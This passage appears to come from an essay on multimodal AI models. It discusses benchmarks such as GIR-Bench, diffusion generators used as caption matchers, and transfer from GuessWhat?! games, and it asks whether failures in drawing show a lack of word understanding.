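GIR-Bench, the benchmark of animals, plants and landmarks that models often recognise better than they draw, also compares two ways of asking for the same drawing. Li and colleagues prompted models to draw each of 300 entities by name ("a photo of" the entity) and by a description that identifies it without naming it. The description of the Charging Bull, for example, mentions a sculpture that Arturo Di Modica cast in 1989 and that now stands near New York's main stock exchange. A model that has learned about the Charging Bull can draw it from either prompt. Every model's drawings were closer to reference photographs when the prompt gave the name.

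The comparison rules out poor drawing as the only explanation, since the entity to be drawn is the same. Recognition is not the obstacle either, since the unified models tested on recognition identified between 87% and 97% of the entities from photographs.

A case involving Bagel shows the loss more precisely. The prompt described a famous speech without quoting its title. Bagel's written reasoning identified the speech as "I Have a Dream" and produced a fuller prompt containing those words, but the picture didn't show them. When Li and colleagues gave Bagel its own fuller prompt as a new request, it drew the text correctly, so the first attempt failed because the words in the reasoning didn't reach the drawing.

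They propose three causes:

- Reasoning takes place in the language part, while training has optimised the image part for attractive pictures more than for following logical conditions.
- In many designs, a small connecting module passes only a limited number of vectors between the parts, so details get lost.
- Training data pair a finished caption with a finished image and rarely show the steps between a request and a picture.

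The first explanation fits the Bagel case, the comparison of names with descriptions, and GPT-Image-2.5's large gain on hidden calculations when a language model rewrote its prompts. The other two are plausible, but no experiment in GIR-Bench varies the connecting module or the training data. Written reasoning does sometimes affect the image. It raised Bagel's score on number problems from 0.056 to 0.249, though the model's score for writing implied text in an image fell from 0.163 to 0.120.

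Some unified models, such as UniWorld and UniPic2, are barely unified. According to Li and colleagues, each attaches an image generator to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an existing vision-language model whose parameters the developers left unchanged. Yet UniWorld had the smallest gap between text and image scores on GapEval's world-knowledge questions, with 93.3% for text and 92.7% for images. Its image score is also hard to reconcile with its result on GIR-Bench, where it drew entities about as well as Bagel.

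### Image generators used as matchers

An image generator can also do a matching task without added parts. The tester adds random noise to a photograph and has the generator predict the noise, guided by each candidate caption in turn. The caption that gives the smallest prediction error, averaged over several noise levels, counts as the generator's answer. This is a purer test of transfer than GapEval, because the same network with the same parameters both generates images and matches captions.

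In *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025) tested three versions of the open generator Stable Diffusion in this way on ten benchmarks, including Winoground. The newest version, SD3-m, beat the CLIP models at judging positions. The CLIP models were usually better on other tasks, and the generators were particularly weak at counting. Drawing skill did not predict matching skill overall. SD3-m is by far the best of the three at drawing, but it averaged 39% on the matching tasks, compared with 43% for the earlier versions.

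The style of the pictures explains part of this. Jeong and colleagues had each version draw images and then match captions to the ones it had drawn correctly. On these images, the versions that drew better also tended to match better, with a correlation of 0.77. Some of the samples are tiny, though. In 400 attempts to draw two objects in a given position, the oldest version got 6 right and SD3-m got 113. When SD3-m had to match captions to the other versions' images, its accuracy fell by more than 30 points on several tasks.

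Reweighting the noise levels could recover much of the loss. Jeong and colleagues used 5% of each benchmark to learn which noise levels to count most and another 5% to check the choice. SD3-m rose from 63% to 98% on a test of matching colours to shapes, and from 30% to 42% on a test of spatial relations. Reweighting can't teach a generator what "red" means, so the method of reading out the answer must have hidden an ability the model already had. A low score in a second family can therefore result from how the model was tested.

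### From guessing games to questions

The group behind the three-family scheme ran the most direct test of whether interactive training carries over. In *An Empirical Study on the Generalization Power of Neural Representations*, Suglia, Bisk and colleagues (2021) trained VLP, a captioning model, on human GuessWhat?! games. Some versions also learned from playing against a trained Oracle. The researchers then trained every version on TDIUC, a question-answering dataset that measures accuracy for each type of question.

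| Training before TDIUC | Mean over question types | Questions about what objects are for | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions only | 68.8% | 31.0% | 67.3% |
| Captions and human games | 70.5% | 42.1% | 69.0% |
| Captions, human games and self-play | 70.9% | 39.2% | 69.4% |

The largest gain, 11 points, was on what objects are for. That makes sense, because players ask things like whether the object is the one with soup in it. But most of the improvement came from recorded human games, where the model imitated conversations it could not influence. Playing its own games raised the mean by only 0.4 points and lowered the score on what objects are for by 3.

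The study is some evidence that material from conversations teaches a model useful things about objects, but weak evidence that the model has to interact to learn them. Since all versions trained on TDIUC before the test, the study measures whether the earlier training helps a model learn TDIUC more than whether what it learned transfers without further training. The study also didn't include a comparison with the same amount of extra training on ordinary questions, which might have helped just as much.

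### Missing understanding or separate parts

Suppose a model reliably picks out the teal shirt, with all the controls in place, but draws a navy one when asked for teal. It may never have understood "teal", or it may have one part that recognises teal and another that draws, with only the first having learned the word.

I think the second usually describes current unified models better, mainly because of the training experiments. In a child, "teal" links what the child hears, sees and says, even if the child only starts saying it later. In Show-o, a new link between a name and a picture could work for drawing but not for answering questions. So the failure in drawing doesn't weaken the evidence about recognition, but it does count against saying that the model understands the word without specifying the task.

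How much failing a drawing test should lower one's confidence that a model understands words depends on how well the model draws. Suppose the model has passed the easy-to-shortcut test from the earlier example, so the probability that it understands is 0.53. It now takes a drawing test. The pass rates for drawing are again invented.

| Drawing test | Passes with understanding | Passes without | Belief if it also draws correctly | Belief if it fails to draw |
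|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that draws well | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Model that draws badly | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.47 |

If the shortcuts for matching and drawing are unrelated, success in both families is equally strong evidence in the two rows. Failure to draw an object is strong evidence against understanding only if the model is able to draw that object. GIR-Bench checks this for landmarks by using prompts that name them. For "teal", a tester could first ask for a shirt in the exact shade, given as a colour code or a sample patch. If the model can draw that shirt but draws a navy one when asked for "teal", the fault is in the link between the word and the colour.
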